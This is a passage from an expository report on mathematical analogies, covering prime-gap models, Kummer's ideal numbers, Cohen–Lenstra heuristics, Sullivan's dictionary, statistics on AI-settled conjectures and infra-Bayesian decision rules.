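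In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the model fails even for some intervals much longer than (ln x)², where the effects of small divisors had seemed likely to cancel. The model predicts that its percentage error for such intervals shrinks as x grows. Near 10^100, for example, an interval of length (ln x)³ contains about 12 million numbers, and the model predicts about 53,000 primes among them, give or take a few hundred. Maier showed that for any fixed A > 1, there are arbitrarily large x for which the interval from x to x + (ln x)^A contains more primes than the model predicts, by at least a fixed percentage, and others for which it contains fewer, also by at least a fixed percentage.

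Maier's proof arranges numbers in a table. Q is the product of all primes up to some limit, and each row is a short interval that starts just after a multiple of Q. All the numbers in a column leave the same remainder when divided by Q. If that remainder shares a factor with Q, the column contains no large primes. The other columns each contain roughly the same number of primes. The number of primes in the table therefore depends on how many of the small remainders share no factor with Q.

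When Q = 30, eight of the 30 remainders share no factor with Q, so six consecutive numbers contain 1.6 candidates on average. But the six numbers after a multiple of 30 contain only one, because the second, fourth and sixth are even, the third is divisible by 3 and the fifth by 5. Maier showed that this kind of discrepancy persists, in either direction, for large Q and suitable row lengths.

Such intervals are rare if the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven, is true. In 1943 Atle Selberg showed that, under this hypothesis, Cramér's prediction holds for almost all x once the interval is much longer than (ln x)².

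In the 1990s Andrew Granville revised the model by first removing numbers with small prime factors, where "small" means up to a limit slightly below ln x for numbers between x and 2x. The model then chooses randomly among the remaining numbers, with a higher probability for each to keep the total right. The revised model agrees with Hardy and Littlewood's formula and with Maier's theorem. Intervals of length about (ln x)² that start at a multiple of Q contain about 11% fewer candidates than average, so the revised model predicts that the longest gaps should reach at least 1.12 · (ln x)². Computation can't yet distinguish between Cramér's prediction and Granville's, because the record gap, relative to (ln x)², is 92%, which is below both.

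Granville's model accounts only for the smallest divisors, so its counts of twin primes have larger errors than the real counts seem to have. Banks and colleagues therefore proposed a third model. For every prime p up to some limit, they pick a random remainder and delete all numbers that leave that remainder when divided by p. They set the limit at about n^0.56, which gives the right density. A limit of √n would seem natural, because a number with no prime factor up to its square root is prime, but it leaves about 12% too many numbers, a problem Hardy and Littlewood had already noticed.

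They designed their model to match Hardy and Littlewood's formula, so its success with twin primes is no evidence for it. They did not build in its prediction about the longest gaps, which agrees with Granville's if a widely held conjecture about sieves is true. They also proved that the gaps in their model would sometimes be far longer than (ln x)² if "exceptional" zeros of Dirichlet L-functions existed. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies that there are no such zeros.

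### Lamé's proof and Kummer's ideal numbers

Cramér left out a known fact about the primes. Gabriel Lamé made the opposite mistake and assumed a familiar fact in a setting where it fails. In March 1847 he told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's last theorem. For an odd prime p, he used the factorization

xᵖ + yᵖ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζᵖ⁻¹y),

where ζ is a complex number other than 1 with ζᵖ = 1. When two whole numbers share no prime factor and their product is a pth power, each of them is a pth power. For example, 8 · 27 = 6³, and 8 and 27 are both cubes. Lamé assumed that numbers built from ζ have the same property. If xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ and the factors on the right share nothing, each would then be a pth power. From these powers he hoped to construct a smaller solution, then a smaller one still, and so on forever, which is impossible.

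Joseph Liouville spoke next and objected that this step needs unique factorization, which nobody had proved for the new numbers. In effect, he applied Bartha's test by asking what the argument for whole numbers relies on and whether that has a counterpart in the new numbers.

A simpler number system shows what can go wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Probability and Number Theory Collide — in a Moment* gives the standard example, which adds √−5 to the whole numbers:

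6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

None of these factors breaks up further, which we can show by defining the size of u + v√−5 as u² + 5v². The size of a product is the product of the sizes. The four factors have sizes 4, 9, 6 and 6, so breaking one up would require a number of size 2 or 3, but u² + 5v² is never 2 or 3.

Lamé's step fails here as well. The product (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) is 9, which is a square, and the two factors share no divisor except 1 and −1. But neither factor is a square or the negative of a square, because the coefficient of √−5 in (u + v√−5)² is 2uv, which is even.

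Lamé would not have found the problem by testing small cases, because unique factorization holds for numbers built from ζ for every odd prime p up to 19 and fails for every prime from 23 onward. Ernst Kummer had published the failure in 1844. In the spring of 1847 he wrote to Liouville that a new kind of number, which he called ideal, could save unique factorization.

Kummer specified an ideal prime only by a test for whether it divides a given number. He worked with numbers built from ζ, but his idea is easier to see with √−5, where three ideal primes A, B and C are enough to explain the example:

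- A divides u + v√−5 when u + v is even.
- B divides it when u − v is a multiple of 3.
- C divides it when u + v is a multiple of 3.

Then 2 factors as A² and 3 as BC, while 1 + √−5 is AB and 1 − √−5 is AC. Both factorizations of 6 are therefore A²BC, and they look different only because they group the ideal primes differently. The number 2 + √−5 is C², so it is a square after all, but of an ideal prime that is not a number in the system.

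For ideal numbers, Lamé's step is correct. If the factors x + ζⁱy have no common factor and their product is a pth power, then each is Iᵖ for some ideal number I. But the rest of the proof requires I to be an actual number. Kummer put two ideal numbers in the same class if multiplying both by the same ideal number can turn both into actual numbers. The number of classes is the class number h, and Iʰ is always an actual number. If p does not divide h, then ap + bh = 1 for some integers a and b. Since Iᵖ and Iʰ are both actual numbers, I must be one too.

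So Kummer saved the inference from "the product is a pth power" to "each factor is a pth power" for ideal numbers in all cases. When p does not divide h, the inference also holds for actual numbers, up to a factor that divides 1, and he could control those leftover factors and finish the proof. This established Fermat's last theorem for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. When p divides h, the argument fails at the step from ideal numbers back to actual numbers. Andrew Wiles's proof of the full theorem in the 1990s used elliptic curves instead.

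Kummer's ideal numbers mattered far more than the cases of Fermat's Last Theorem that they settled. Richard Dedekind turned them into the modern theory of ideals, which works in every number field. The class groups studied in Iwasawa theory come from that theory.

### Class groups as random groups

Kummer's classes form a group under multiplication, called the class group, which has size h. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed a model, again based on chance, of what class groups usually look like. They considered imaginary quadratic fields, which come from adding the square root of a negative number such as −5 to the fractions. For each odd prime ℓ, they looked at the part of the class group whose elements have order a power of ℓ. They conjectured that this part is a given group A with probability proportional to 1/|Aut(A)|, where |Aut(A)| is the number of ways to rearrange the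 elements of A without changing how they combine. For example, of the two commutative groups with nine elements, the one made up of the multiples of a single element has 6 such rearrangements and the other has 48, so the first should turn up eight times as often.

Under this rule, the chance that ℓ does not divide the class number is (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 1/ℓ²)(1 − 1/ℓ³) …, which is about 0.56 for ℓ = 3. So 3 should divide about 44% of class numbers, more than a third. Ellenberg (2026), in *Recent progress around Cohen–Lenstra heuristics*, recounts that Cohen and Lenstra relied on earlier computer calculations, including Duncan Buell's calculations for about a million class groups, and reported a figure of 43%. They knew this figure when they chose their model, so it was not an independent test.

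Extending the model to other cases exposed several errors. The original rule failed worst for ℓ = 2, where Ellenberg calls it "catastrophically false". Each prime factor of d contributes to the 2-part of the class group that comes from √−d, so the average size of that part grows without limit. The repair is to look only at the squares in the class group. Frank Gerth conjectured that these follow the Cohen–Lenstra rule, and Alexander Smith has proved this for the full distribution.

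Gunter Malle found a less obvious error in 2008. He computed class groups for fields made by adding a square root to a number system that contains the cube roots of 1, and the results for ℓ = 3 did not fit the conjecture. Function fields help explain why. There the ℓ-part of the class group corresponds to points that the Frobenius map leaves fixed, and a pairing links these to points that the map multiplies by q, the number of constants. If q leaves remainder 1 on division by ℓ, which happens exactly when the constants include the ℓth roots of 1, the pairing links the fixed points to one another. This gives the group extra structure, and random matrices that respect the pairing lead to a different distribution. Malle saw that the conjecture needed changing, but working out the right change took years. Will Sawin and Melanie Matchett Wood published a convincing general version in 2023.

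Another error came from ordering the fields by discriminant, the usual measure of a field's size. Alex Bartel and Lenstra found counterexamples to a generalization of the original conjecture under this ordering. A single smaller field can be contained in a fixed share of all the fields listed, and any peculiarity of its class group then biases the statistics. Ordering fields by the product of their ramified primes, which are roughly the primes that divide the discriminant, seems to avoid the problem.

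The best theoretical evidence for the model comes from function fields too. In 2016 Ellenberg, Akshay Venkatesh and Craig Westerland proved an approximate form of the prediction for quadratic function fields, with an error that vanishes as q grows. They expressed the average number of ways to map a class group onto a fixed group A as a ratio between the numbers of points on two geometric spaces, then used topology to estimate both numbers. In 2025 Aaron Landesman and Ishan Levy obtained the exact predicted averages, but only when q is large enough compared with A, so for any one q their theorem covers finitely many groups.

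This evidence is stronger than a general resemblance between the two kinds of field, because function fields also account for the exceptions that Malle found. But it is not a proof for number fields, where nobody has a counterpart of those spaces.

For imaginary quadratic fields, the model predicts that a class group has on average one map onto the group with ℓ elements. Adding the map that sends everything to zero gives an average of two maps, which equals the average number of elements x with ℓx = 0. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971, and Google DeepMind proved it for ℓ = 5 in December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a system of AI agents called Cogentic, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, found the proof.

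Kannan Soundararajan's 2000 bound for ℓ = 5, the best before this work, did not show that the average stays finite. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes how Cogentic improved on that bound. If 5x = 0 and y = 2x, then 2y = 4x = −x. So the system replaced the single degree-5 condition with two linked conditions, 2x = y and 2y = −x, each of total degree 3, which brought the problem closer to the case that Davenport and Heilbronn had solved. It then used ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that evolve, to show that the remaining errors cancel.

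An average of 2 limits the distribution without fully determining it. If 5 divides the class number, at least five elements satisfy 5x = 0, and otherwise only one does. So if a share s of the fields has a class number divisible by 5, the average is at least 1 + 4s, and s can be at most 25%. The model predicts 24%, and Cohen and Lenstra reported 23.5%.

### Sullivan's dictionary

In the 1980s Dennis Sullivan drew up a dictionary between two subjects that both produce fractals on the sphere, meaning the complex plane plus a point at infinity. One subject is the study of Kleinian groups, which are discrete groups of transformations z → (az + b)/(cz + d). In a discrete group, the transformations that move points cannot come arbitrarily close to the identity, which leaves every point where it is. If we apply all of a group's transformations to one point, the images pile up along the group's limit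 set. The other subject is the iteration of rational maps, which are ratios of polynomials, such as z² + c. The Julia set of a rational map is the set of points near which tiny differences in the starting point grow large after many steps. The rest of the sphere is the Fatou set.

| Kleinian groups with finitely many generators | Rational maps of degree at least 2 |
|---|---|
| limit set | Julia set |
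| rest of the sphere | Fatou set |
| Ahlfors's finiteness theorem (1964) | no wandering domains (Sullivan, 1985) |
| the limit set has zero area or is the whole sphere: true | the Julia set has zero area or is the whole sphere: false |

The dictionary's great success was the theorem that rational maps have no wandering domains. A rational map sends each connected piece of its Fatou set onto another piece. Pierre Fatou asked around 1920 whether a piece could wander, meaning that its images never repeat. Sullivan proved that none can by adapting a method that Lars Ahlfors had used for Kleinian groups. Ahlfors took a group with finitely many generators and treated points outside its limit set as the same if the group moves one to the other. He showed that the result is finitely many surfaces of a simple kind. Otherwise one could deform the group in infinitely many independent ways, which is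 impossible because finitely many numbers determine it.

In Sullivan's version, 2d + 1 complex numbers determine a rational map of degree d. Sullivan supposed that some piece of the Fatou set wanders. We can draw a tiny ellipse at each of its points, in any pattern, and use the map to carry the pattern to all the earlier and later pieces. The patterns never conflict, because no piece ever returns to itself. A theorem of Ahlfors and Lipman Bers provides a deformation of the sphere that turns all the ellipses into circles, and the deformed map is again a rational map of degree d. There are infinitely many independent patterns, and Sullivan showed that enough of them produce different maps that more than 2d + 1 numbers would be needed to describe those maps, which is a contradiction.

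Everything essential in Ahlfors's argument had a counterpart for rational maps. The number of parameters matters, since in 1976 Noel Baker constructed a function that does have a wandering domain, and his function is an infinite product, so no finite list of coefficients determines it.

In the 1960s Ahlfors conjectured that the limit set of a Kleinian group with finitely many generators either has zero area or is the whole sphere. By analogy, one would expect the same of Julia sets, and mathematicians had proved both statements in the best-behaved cases. In 2004 Ian Agol and, independently, Danny Calegari and David Gabai completed the proof for Kleinian groups. A year later Xavier Buff and Arnaud Chéritat announced that the statement about Julia sets is false, even for quadratic polynomials.

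Buff and Chéritat follow a plan by Adrien Douady. They start with a quadratic polynomial for which the points that never escape to infinity form a set with an interior, then repeatedly change a coefficient slightly. Each change brings escaping points closer to every point of the set but removes only a tiny fraction of its area. If the fractions removed are at most 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the area survives. In the limit the set has no interior, so it equals its boundary, which is the Julia set. The Julia set can't be the whole sphere, because points far from zero still escape.

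The proof for Kleinian groups relies on the fact that their transformations also act on three-dimensional hyperbolic space, which has the sphere as its boundary. Agol, Calegari and Gabai showed that the resulting three-dimensional shapes have a simple structure far from their center, and earlier work had shown that this implies Ahlfors's conjecture. A rational map of degree 2 or more is not invertible and has no such action. But nobody could have used this difference to reject the analogy in the 1980s or 1990s, because Ahlfors's conjecture did not yet have a complete proof.

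Zero area had been attractive largely because it would settle a question about deformations. Ellipses drawn on a set of zero area have no effect, so every deformation of the map would have to come from the Fatou set. The same conclusion follows from the weaker claim that no pattern of ellipses on the Julia set is compatible with the map. Sullivan had proved the corresponding claim for limit sets in 1981. For rational maps it became a conjecture, with an exception for one well-understood family. Buff and Chéritat's polynomials satisfy the weaker claim even though their Julia sets have positive area.

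## What separated the good bets from the bad ones

Most of the other mathematical cases gave more warning than the area of Julia sets did. The table compares thirteen of them.

| Transfer | Missing ingredient | Early evidence | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, from triangles to tetrahedra | none, if one uses averaging | a calculation with one tetrahedron | true |
| No wandering domains, from Kleinian groups to rational maps | none | true for the best-behaved maps | true (1985) |
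| Factoring by roots, from polynomials to sin(x)/x | a finite number of roots | the sum of a thousand terms | true |
| Parity, from countable to polynomial-size circuits | an endless supply of later bits | true for two layers | true (1981) |
| Mordell's conjecture, from function fields to number fields | a derivative (Manin) or a finiteness theorem (Parshin) | finitely many whole-number points (Siegel, 1929) | true (1983) |
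| Riemann hypothesis, from function fields to whole numbers | a surface (Weil) or a derivative (Stepanov) | all computed zeros on the line | true (2026) |
| Mason–Stothers theorem, from polynomials to whole numbers | a derivative | 1 + 80 = 81 | false; proof of a weaker form announced |
| Unique factorization, from whole numbers to Lamé's numbers | division with remainder | true up to p = 19 | false; repaired with ideal numbers |
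| Prime patterns, from random numbers to primes | independence of neighbors | wrong for n and n + 1 | false; repaired |
| Class groups, from random groups to real ones | any actual randomness | a good fit, but known beforehand | false in some cases; repaired |
| Zero area, from limit sets to Julia sets | an action on three-dimensional space | true in the best-behaved cases | false (2005) |
| Diagonalization, from Turing's theorem to P ≠ NP | one machine that can contradict every fast program | P differs from exponential time | open; barrier result since 1975 |
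| Isomorphism, from listable sets to NP-complete sets | time for a long search | all known examples fit, but the sample was biased | open, with serious doubts |

As first stated, six of these claims turned out true, five turned out false, and two are still open. The cases are famous or instructive, so these proportions don't show how often analogies usually succeed. In the table, both transfers that lacked no ingredient succeeded. Of the eleven that lacked at least one, four succeeded, five failed and two are undecided, so a missing ingredient is poor evidence about whether a claim is true.

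### Five questions

The checklist below is this report's own, drawn from a few chosen cases. Nobody has tested it as a method, and other cases might have led to different questions.

1. Does the proof transfer or only the statement, and what is the missing ingredient?
2. Is there a common generalization of the two theories, or a limiting case in which they agree?
3. Has the analogy passed early tests that it could have failed?
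4. Is there a barrier result?
5. What by-products remain if the analogy fails?

If the source proof works in the target with small changes, that settles the question. Otherwise, the judgment depends heavily on which source proof one examines, as Manin's and Parshin's proofs of Mordell's conjecture for function fields show, so it helps to go through every known source proof and note what the ingredient the target lacks does in each. When the source statement has no proof, there is nothing to examine in this way, and a general impression of similarity is a poor substitute.

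A common generalization is a theory that covers both the source and the target. For example, every number system that allows division with remainder has unique factorization, which is why whole numbers and polynomials both have it. Agreement in a limiting case is weaker evidence for an analogy. If we remove the time limits from the definitions of P and NP, we get the decidable and the listable sets, so complexity theory agrees with computability theory in the limit. In computability theory, we can decide any set that is listable and has a listable complement by running two searches at once, but most experts think the corresponding theorem fails under a time limit.

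Bayes's rule shows why an early test must be one the analogy could have failed. Suppose a conjecture has a 50% chance of being true and, if true, is certain to pass some test. Passing raises that chance to only about 53% if a false conjecture would pass nine times out of ten, but to about 91% if a false one would pass one time in ten. The known examples behind the Berman–Hartmanis conjecture were the first, weaker kind of evidence, and Lamé could have had seven successes in a row before his first failure.

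A barrier result counts against a program only if the result covers the kind of proof the researchers plan to use. The proof of IP = PSPACE, for example, got past an oracle result by using a method that the result did not cover. The absence of a barrier result is only mildly encouraging, because in a small field perhaps nobody has looked for one.

By-products require a change to the earlier formula for the value of working on a conjecture, which gave no credit for work that leaves the matter undecided. Let B be the expected value of results that hold whether or not the conjecture is true. The work is then worth

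p · a · T + (1 − p) · b · F + B − C,

where p is the probability that the conjecture is true, a and b are the chances of settling it if it is true or false, T and F are the values of finding that out, and C is the cost. Mahaney's theorem belongs in B for the Berman–Hartmanis conjecture. It helps to name the by-products beforehand and to ask whether anyone outside the program would want them, since almost any output can look like a by-product afterward.

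### The Riemann hypothesis as it looked in 1980

A list of questions drawn from cases with known outcomes will fit those outcomes. A fairer test is to answer the questions using only what people knew at the time. For example, they could be applied to the hope, as it stood around 1980, of carrying a function-field proof over to the Riemann hypothesis.

Weil, Stepanov and Deligne had each given a source proof, but nobody knew of a substitute in the whole numbers for the surface, the derivative or the Frobenius map that these proofs needed. The short proof that whole numbers have no useful derivative would have counted heavily against the attempt to adapt them.

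The two theories did have a common generalization. Number theorists group number fields and function fields over finite fields together as "global fields", and they had proved many theorems that cover both. John Tate's 1950 thesis proved the functional equation, a symmetry of the zeta function, by an argument that works for both. But this argument doesn't show where the zeros are.

Early computer tests had located tens of millions of zeros, all on the critical line. This was encouraging, since a single exception would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis, but it was not evidence that any particular way of proving the hypothesis would work. Iwasawa's 1959 formula was better evidence about the method because he found it by replacing a missing ingredient, although the formula does not concern the zeros of ζ.

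The one barrier result dated from 1936, when Davenport and Heilbronn constructed a function with the same kind of functional equation as the zeta function but with infinitely many zeros off the critical line. A proof that relied on the functional equation alone therefore could not work. Their function is not a product over the primes, so the result did not rule out proofs that also use the primes.

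By-products were the strongest point in the program's favor. By 1980 they included Deligne's theorem, Ramanujan's conjecture and Iwasawa's theory.

A careful judge would have concluded that the hypothesis was probably true, that this route was unlikely to prove it soon, and that the work was worth doing for its other results. This judgment holds up well. The proof took another 46 years, and in the meantime the comparison helped produce Faltings's theorem and the proof of Iwasawa's main conjecture. The judge's only mistake would have been to treat the missing derivative as a reason to think Stepanov's route would never work.

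It is hard to see how anyone could have avoided that mistake. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the tools behind the proof's one hard estimate, including Galois representations attached to automorphic forms, and theta lifts and bounds of the kind used in Iwasawa theory. Much of this mathematics did not exist in 1980. Even after Alpöge posted the finished proof, his outline of the idea made no sense to experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

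### Does an essential difference sink an analogy?

The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample to Hesse's rule that a known essential difference defeats an argument by analogy, even though the difference in this case had been proved. Stepanov's proof ultimately depends on a number that can be made large and that divides the error, and the length of a chain of theta lifts turned out to be such a number.

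An essential difference between the two settings therefore rules out a particular proof, but rejecting the analogy itself requires stronger evidence, such as a counterexample to the statement or a barrier result broad enough to cover any substitute proof.

This makes analogies too easy to defend, because supporters of any stalled program can say that a substitute will turn up. Someone could have said so about Julia sets in 2004 and been refuted a year later. A missing ingredient should lower a, the chance that the work will settle the conjecture if it is true, but leave p, the probability that it is true, mostly unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 95% and T is 1,000. If the missing ingredient cuts a from 5% to 0.1% for a year's work, the first term of the formula falls from 47.5 to 0.95. Whether the work is worth doing then depends almost entirely on the by-products.

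The list works less well for the conjecture about the area of Julia sets, judged as of 1990. There was no complete proof in the source field. The conjecture held in the best-behaved cases, the same dictionary had recently produced the theorem on wandering domains, and nobody had found a barrier. These last three facts would have encouraged belief in the conjecture, which was false. But working on it would still have been reasonable, since refuting it was also a major result.

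### How often conjectures turn out to be true

Two tests in hindsight can't establish how reliable the questions are. In 2026, AI systems began to settle large numbers of conjectures, which provides larger samples, though each has its own bias.

The least selective one comes from *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, by Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026). They randomly sampled 200 recent mathematics papers that contained an apparently open conjecture, picked one such conjecture from each, and gave OpenAI models up to three attempts at each conjecture. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. Of these answers, 84% passed a check by a fresh copy of the same model.

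Even if all 125 answers were correct, the share of false conjectures would remain uncertain, because the other 75 are unresolved. Between 70 and 145 of the 200 would be false, or 35% to 72.5%. Many of the counterexamples also refute only a conjecture's wording. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. The papers' authors may have forgotten to exclude these cases. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

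Problems were resolved as false less often in papers that people chose to write. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) searched 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 for disclosed AI use. Papers in which AI had made a substantive contribution dealt with 717 named open problems, and their authors described 329 as resolved true and 181 as resolved false. About 35% of the fully resolved problems were false, compared with 56% of the answers in the random sample. But someone had found these problems worth naming and writing up, and the labels come from the papers' own authors.

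OpenAI's October 6 release is a third sample, selected inside the company. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with results out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model. OpenAI presented about 234 of the 372 (63%) as fully solved, or 6% of those attempted, and had withdrawn three of the proofs by October 10. Counterexamples account for 78 of the 372 results (21%). That is not the share of conjectures that were false, because a general argument can also disprove a conjecture, and a conjecture can be false without anyone having constructed a counterexample.

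Other bulk results are even harder to turn into rates. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarizes a May paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose system checks its proofs in Lean. The system solved 9 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, but these totals alone don't give a success rate or the share of conjectures that are false. Another project evaluated 700 Erdős problems labeled "open" and reported 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 in 700 is not a proof-success rate either, because some of the 13 were solutions the AI found in existing papers and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

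A more basic problem with all these samples is that the share of false conjectures among settled ones can be far from the share among all conjectures. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) notes that disproof is an attractive target for AI search because a single exception is enough to refute a claim about every object of some kind. Suppose only 20% of conjectures are false, but a system refutes half of the false ones and proves a tenth of the true ones. Out of 100 conjectures, it would refute 10 and prove 8, so 56% of those it settled would be false.

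The samples don't record which conjectures came from an analogy between two theories, so they don't give a base rate for such conjectures. Someone could estimate one from a random sample like Jenne and colleagues' by marking each conjecture that its authors justify by a result in a neighboring theory. If those conjectures fared no better than the rest, the resemblance between the theories would have added little evidence.

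One lesson from the random sample is that a first attempt at refutation is now very cheap. The typical cost was about a dollar per conjecture, and about 60% of the counterexamples that came from the first two attempts and passed the check were ones a specialist would routinely try. Researchers have little excuse for spending a year on a precisely stated conjecture without trying this first.

Progress is also hard to judge from outside. Failed attempts often contained five or more proved statements and seemed nearly finished. But neither their length nor the number of statements predicted whether the next attempt would succeed, so a long list of lemmas is weak evidence that the main theorem is close. A language model's advance ratings of how solvable each conjecture looked did only slightly better. They averaged 0.34 for conjectures that the models went on to prove and 0.26 for those that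 stayed unresolved, with a large overlap. Partial results can still be useful, since 7 of the 11 proofs found on the third attempt built on results from earlier attempts.

### Near and distant analogies

Psychologists have studied which analogies people think of, which is a separate question from which analogies are correct. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment by Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino in which people had to argue for a course of action in a situation that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film as an analogy when the situation also resembled it on the surface, and 30% did when only the underlying relations matched.

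If researchers are at all like these participants, they too often think of analogies between theories that merely look alike, with similar notation or names. Gentner adds that experts are better at recalling cases with the same underlying structure, and that the inferences still need to be checked in the target theory.

Studies of working scientists and designers also suggest that useful analogies tend to be close. In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed meetings in molecular biology laboratories, where scientists compared their results mostly with other biological experiments and rarely with anything outside biology. Joel Chan, Steven Dow and Christian Schunn found that ideas on a design website tended to do better when they were inspired by conceptually closer sources. Brian Uzzi and colleagues found that the most cited scientific papers tend to combine mostly conventional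 sets of references with a few unusual ones.

These findings are only loosely relevant to transfers between mathematical theories. Citations and judges' opinions measure influence or appeal, and a false conjecture can have both. "Close" is also relative. By Dunbar's standard, every case in the table is a close analogy because both sides are mathematics, yet the outcomes range from a proof that carries over in one line to a false statement.

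### Failures that leave no record

Researchers rarely publish an analogy that led nowhere, so any list of cases, including the thirteen above, probably contains too many successes. One reply is that mathematicians record their failures better than researchers in most fields do, because the refutation of a conjecture is a theorem, and so is a barrier result. Buff and Chéritat's Julia sets and the Baker–Gill–Solovay oracles, for example, are both well known.

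This reply is right about failures that end in a theorem, but many attempts just get stuck. A mathematician who spent 1975 looking for a substitute for the derivative and then gave up would have had nothing to publish. The published record leaves out many attempts that settled nothing, so it makes a and b in the formula look too large. It also makes B look too large, because a program that produced no by-products is easy to forget. The bias in p could go in either direction.

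AI research shows how much unreported attempts can change the apparent success rate. When OpenAI announced ten solved problems in August 2026, at a cost of less than $2,000 each, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. For its October release, OpenAI also published statistics on the number of problems attempted, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues contrast the resulting success rate of about 9% (372 out of about 4,000) with 45% from an earlier announcement.

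## Replacing one probability distribution with a set of them

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who also writes as "Diffractor", introduced infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020. Its limits are unusually well documented because they publish theorems about what it cannot do as well as what it can. Like Kummer's ideal numbers, their sets of distributions are new objects meant to restore an old theorem in a setting where it fails.

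### Regret and realizability

The simplest form of the old theorem concerns bandits, named after slot machines. In each round, an agent pulls one of k arms and receives a reward. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent doesn't know. The agent's regret after N rounds is N times the average reward of the best arm, minus the agent's expected total reward.

A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, then pulls the arm with the highest score. If the score is accurate, the agent has chosen well. If it is too high, the agent learns this and lowers the score, which can't happen very often. For rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the known bound

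regret ≤ 8√(kN ln N) + 3k.

With two arms, regret is at most 0.34 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.042 per round over a million. No algorithm can do much better, since every algorithm has regret of at least √(kN)/10 in some environment.

The bound requires realizability, which means the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Here, each hypothesis assigns one fixed distribution to each arm. If an opponent changes the rewards in response to the agent's choices, every hypothesis is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

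An agent can't avoid this problem by considering every possibility, because theorems about the limits of learning rule that out, as Gelb (2025) points out in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. An agent in the physical world is also much smaller than its surroundings. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the world performs far more computation than the agent can.

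Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and ensure only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) that this works for bandits when the class is small. But the regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, and there are impossibility results for infinite classes. In reinforcement learning, where actions also change the agent's situation, agnostic learning usually requires an infeasible amount of data. These limits were a good reason to look for another way to weaken realizability.

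### Choosing by the worst case

Kosoy gives an example of a hypothesis that leaves part of the world unspecified. A city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day, and the residents of one neighborhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their total number of trips is predictable on average, but the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis can fix the expected total and include every probability distribution with that expected total.

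Formally, a hypothesis h assigns to each action a a closed convex set h(a) of distributions over outcomes. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. This requirement costs nothing, because adding mixtures never changes the worst case. The value of an action is its lowest expected reward,

v(a) = min over P in h(a) of E_P[reward],

and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. The sets and the rule come from an older field called imprecise probability, so this part of the theory was not new.

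Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use an example with two arms that pay either 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round for unknown reasons. The values are

v(arm 1) = 0.3 and v(arm 2) = 0.4,

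so the agent chooses arm 2. At worst it loses 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round compared with the other arm, whereas an agent that always chose arm 1 could lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

A Bayesian agent needs a prior before it can choose. With a uniform prior, the arms' expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent also picks arm 2. If it is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it picks arm 1. The example therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior, but not that every reasonable prior does badly.

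The worst-case rule can also be too cautious. If arm 1 paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and arm 2 with a probability of exactly 0.31, an agent following the rule would still choose arm 2.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

Applying Bayes's rule to each distribution in the set, the obvious way to learn from an observation, can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, bets on red or black, and wins $1 if the bet is right.

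Let β be the share of black balls, which is between 0 and 2/3. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins whenever the ball isn't red, so its value is 2/3. A plan to bet on red wins with probability 1 − β, which could be as low as 1/3, so the agent should plan to bet on black.

Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. By Bayes's rule, the probability of black is β/(1/3 + β), which could be 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. An agent that updates this way switches to red, although nothing unexpected has happened.

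The infra-Bayesian update prevents the switch by keeping track of what the agent would have won in the cases that the observation rules out. Each distribution keeps its original probabilities for the remaining cases and gains an offset, equal to the expected reward from the excluded ones. Here the offset is the probability of yellow, 2/3 − β, times $1. The new values are

- red: 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which is 1/3 at worst
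- black: β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3.

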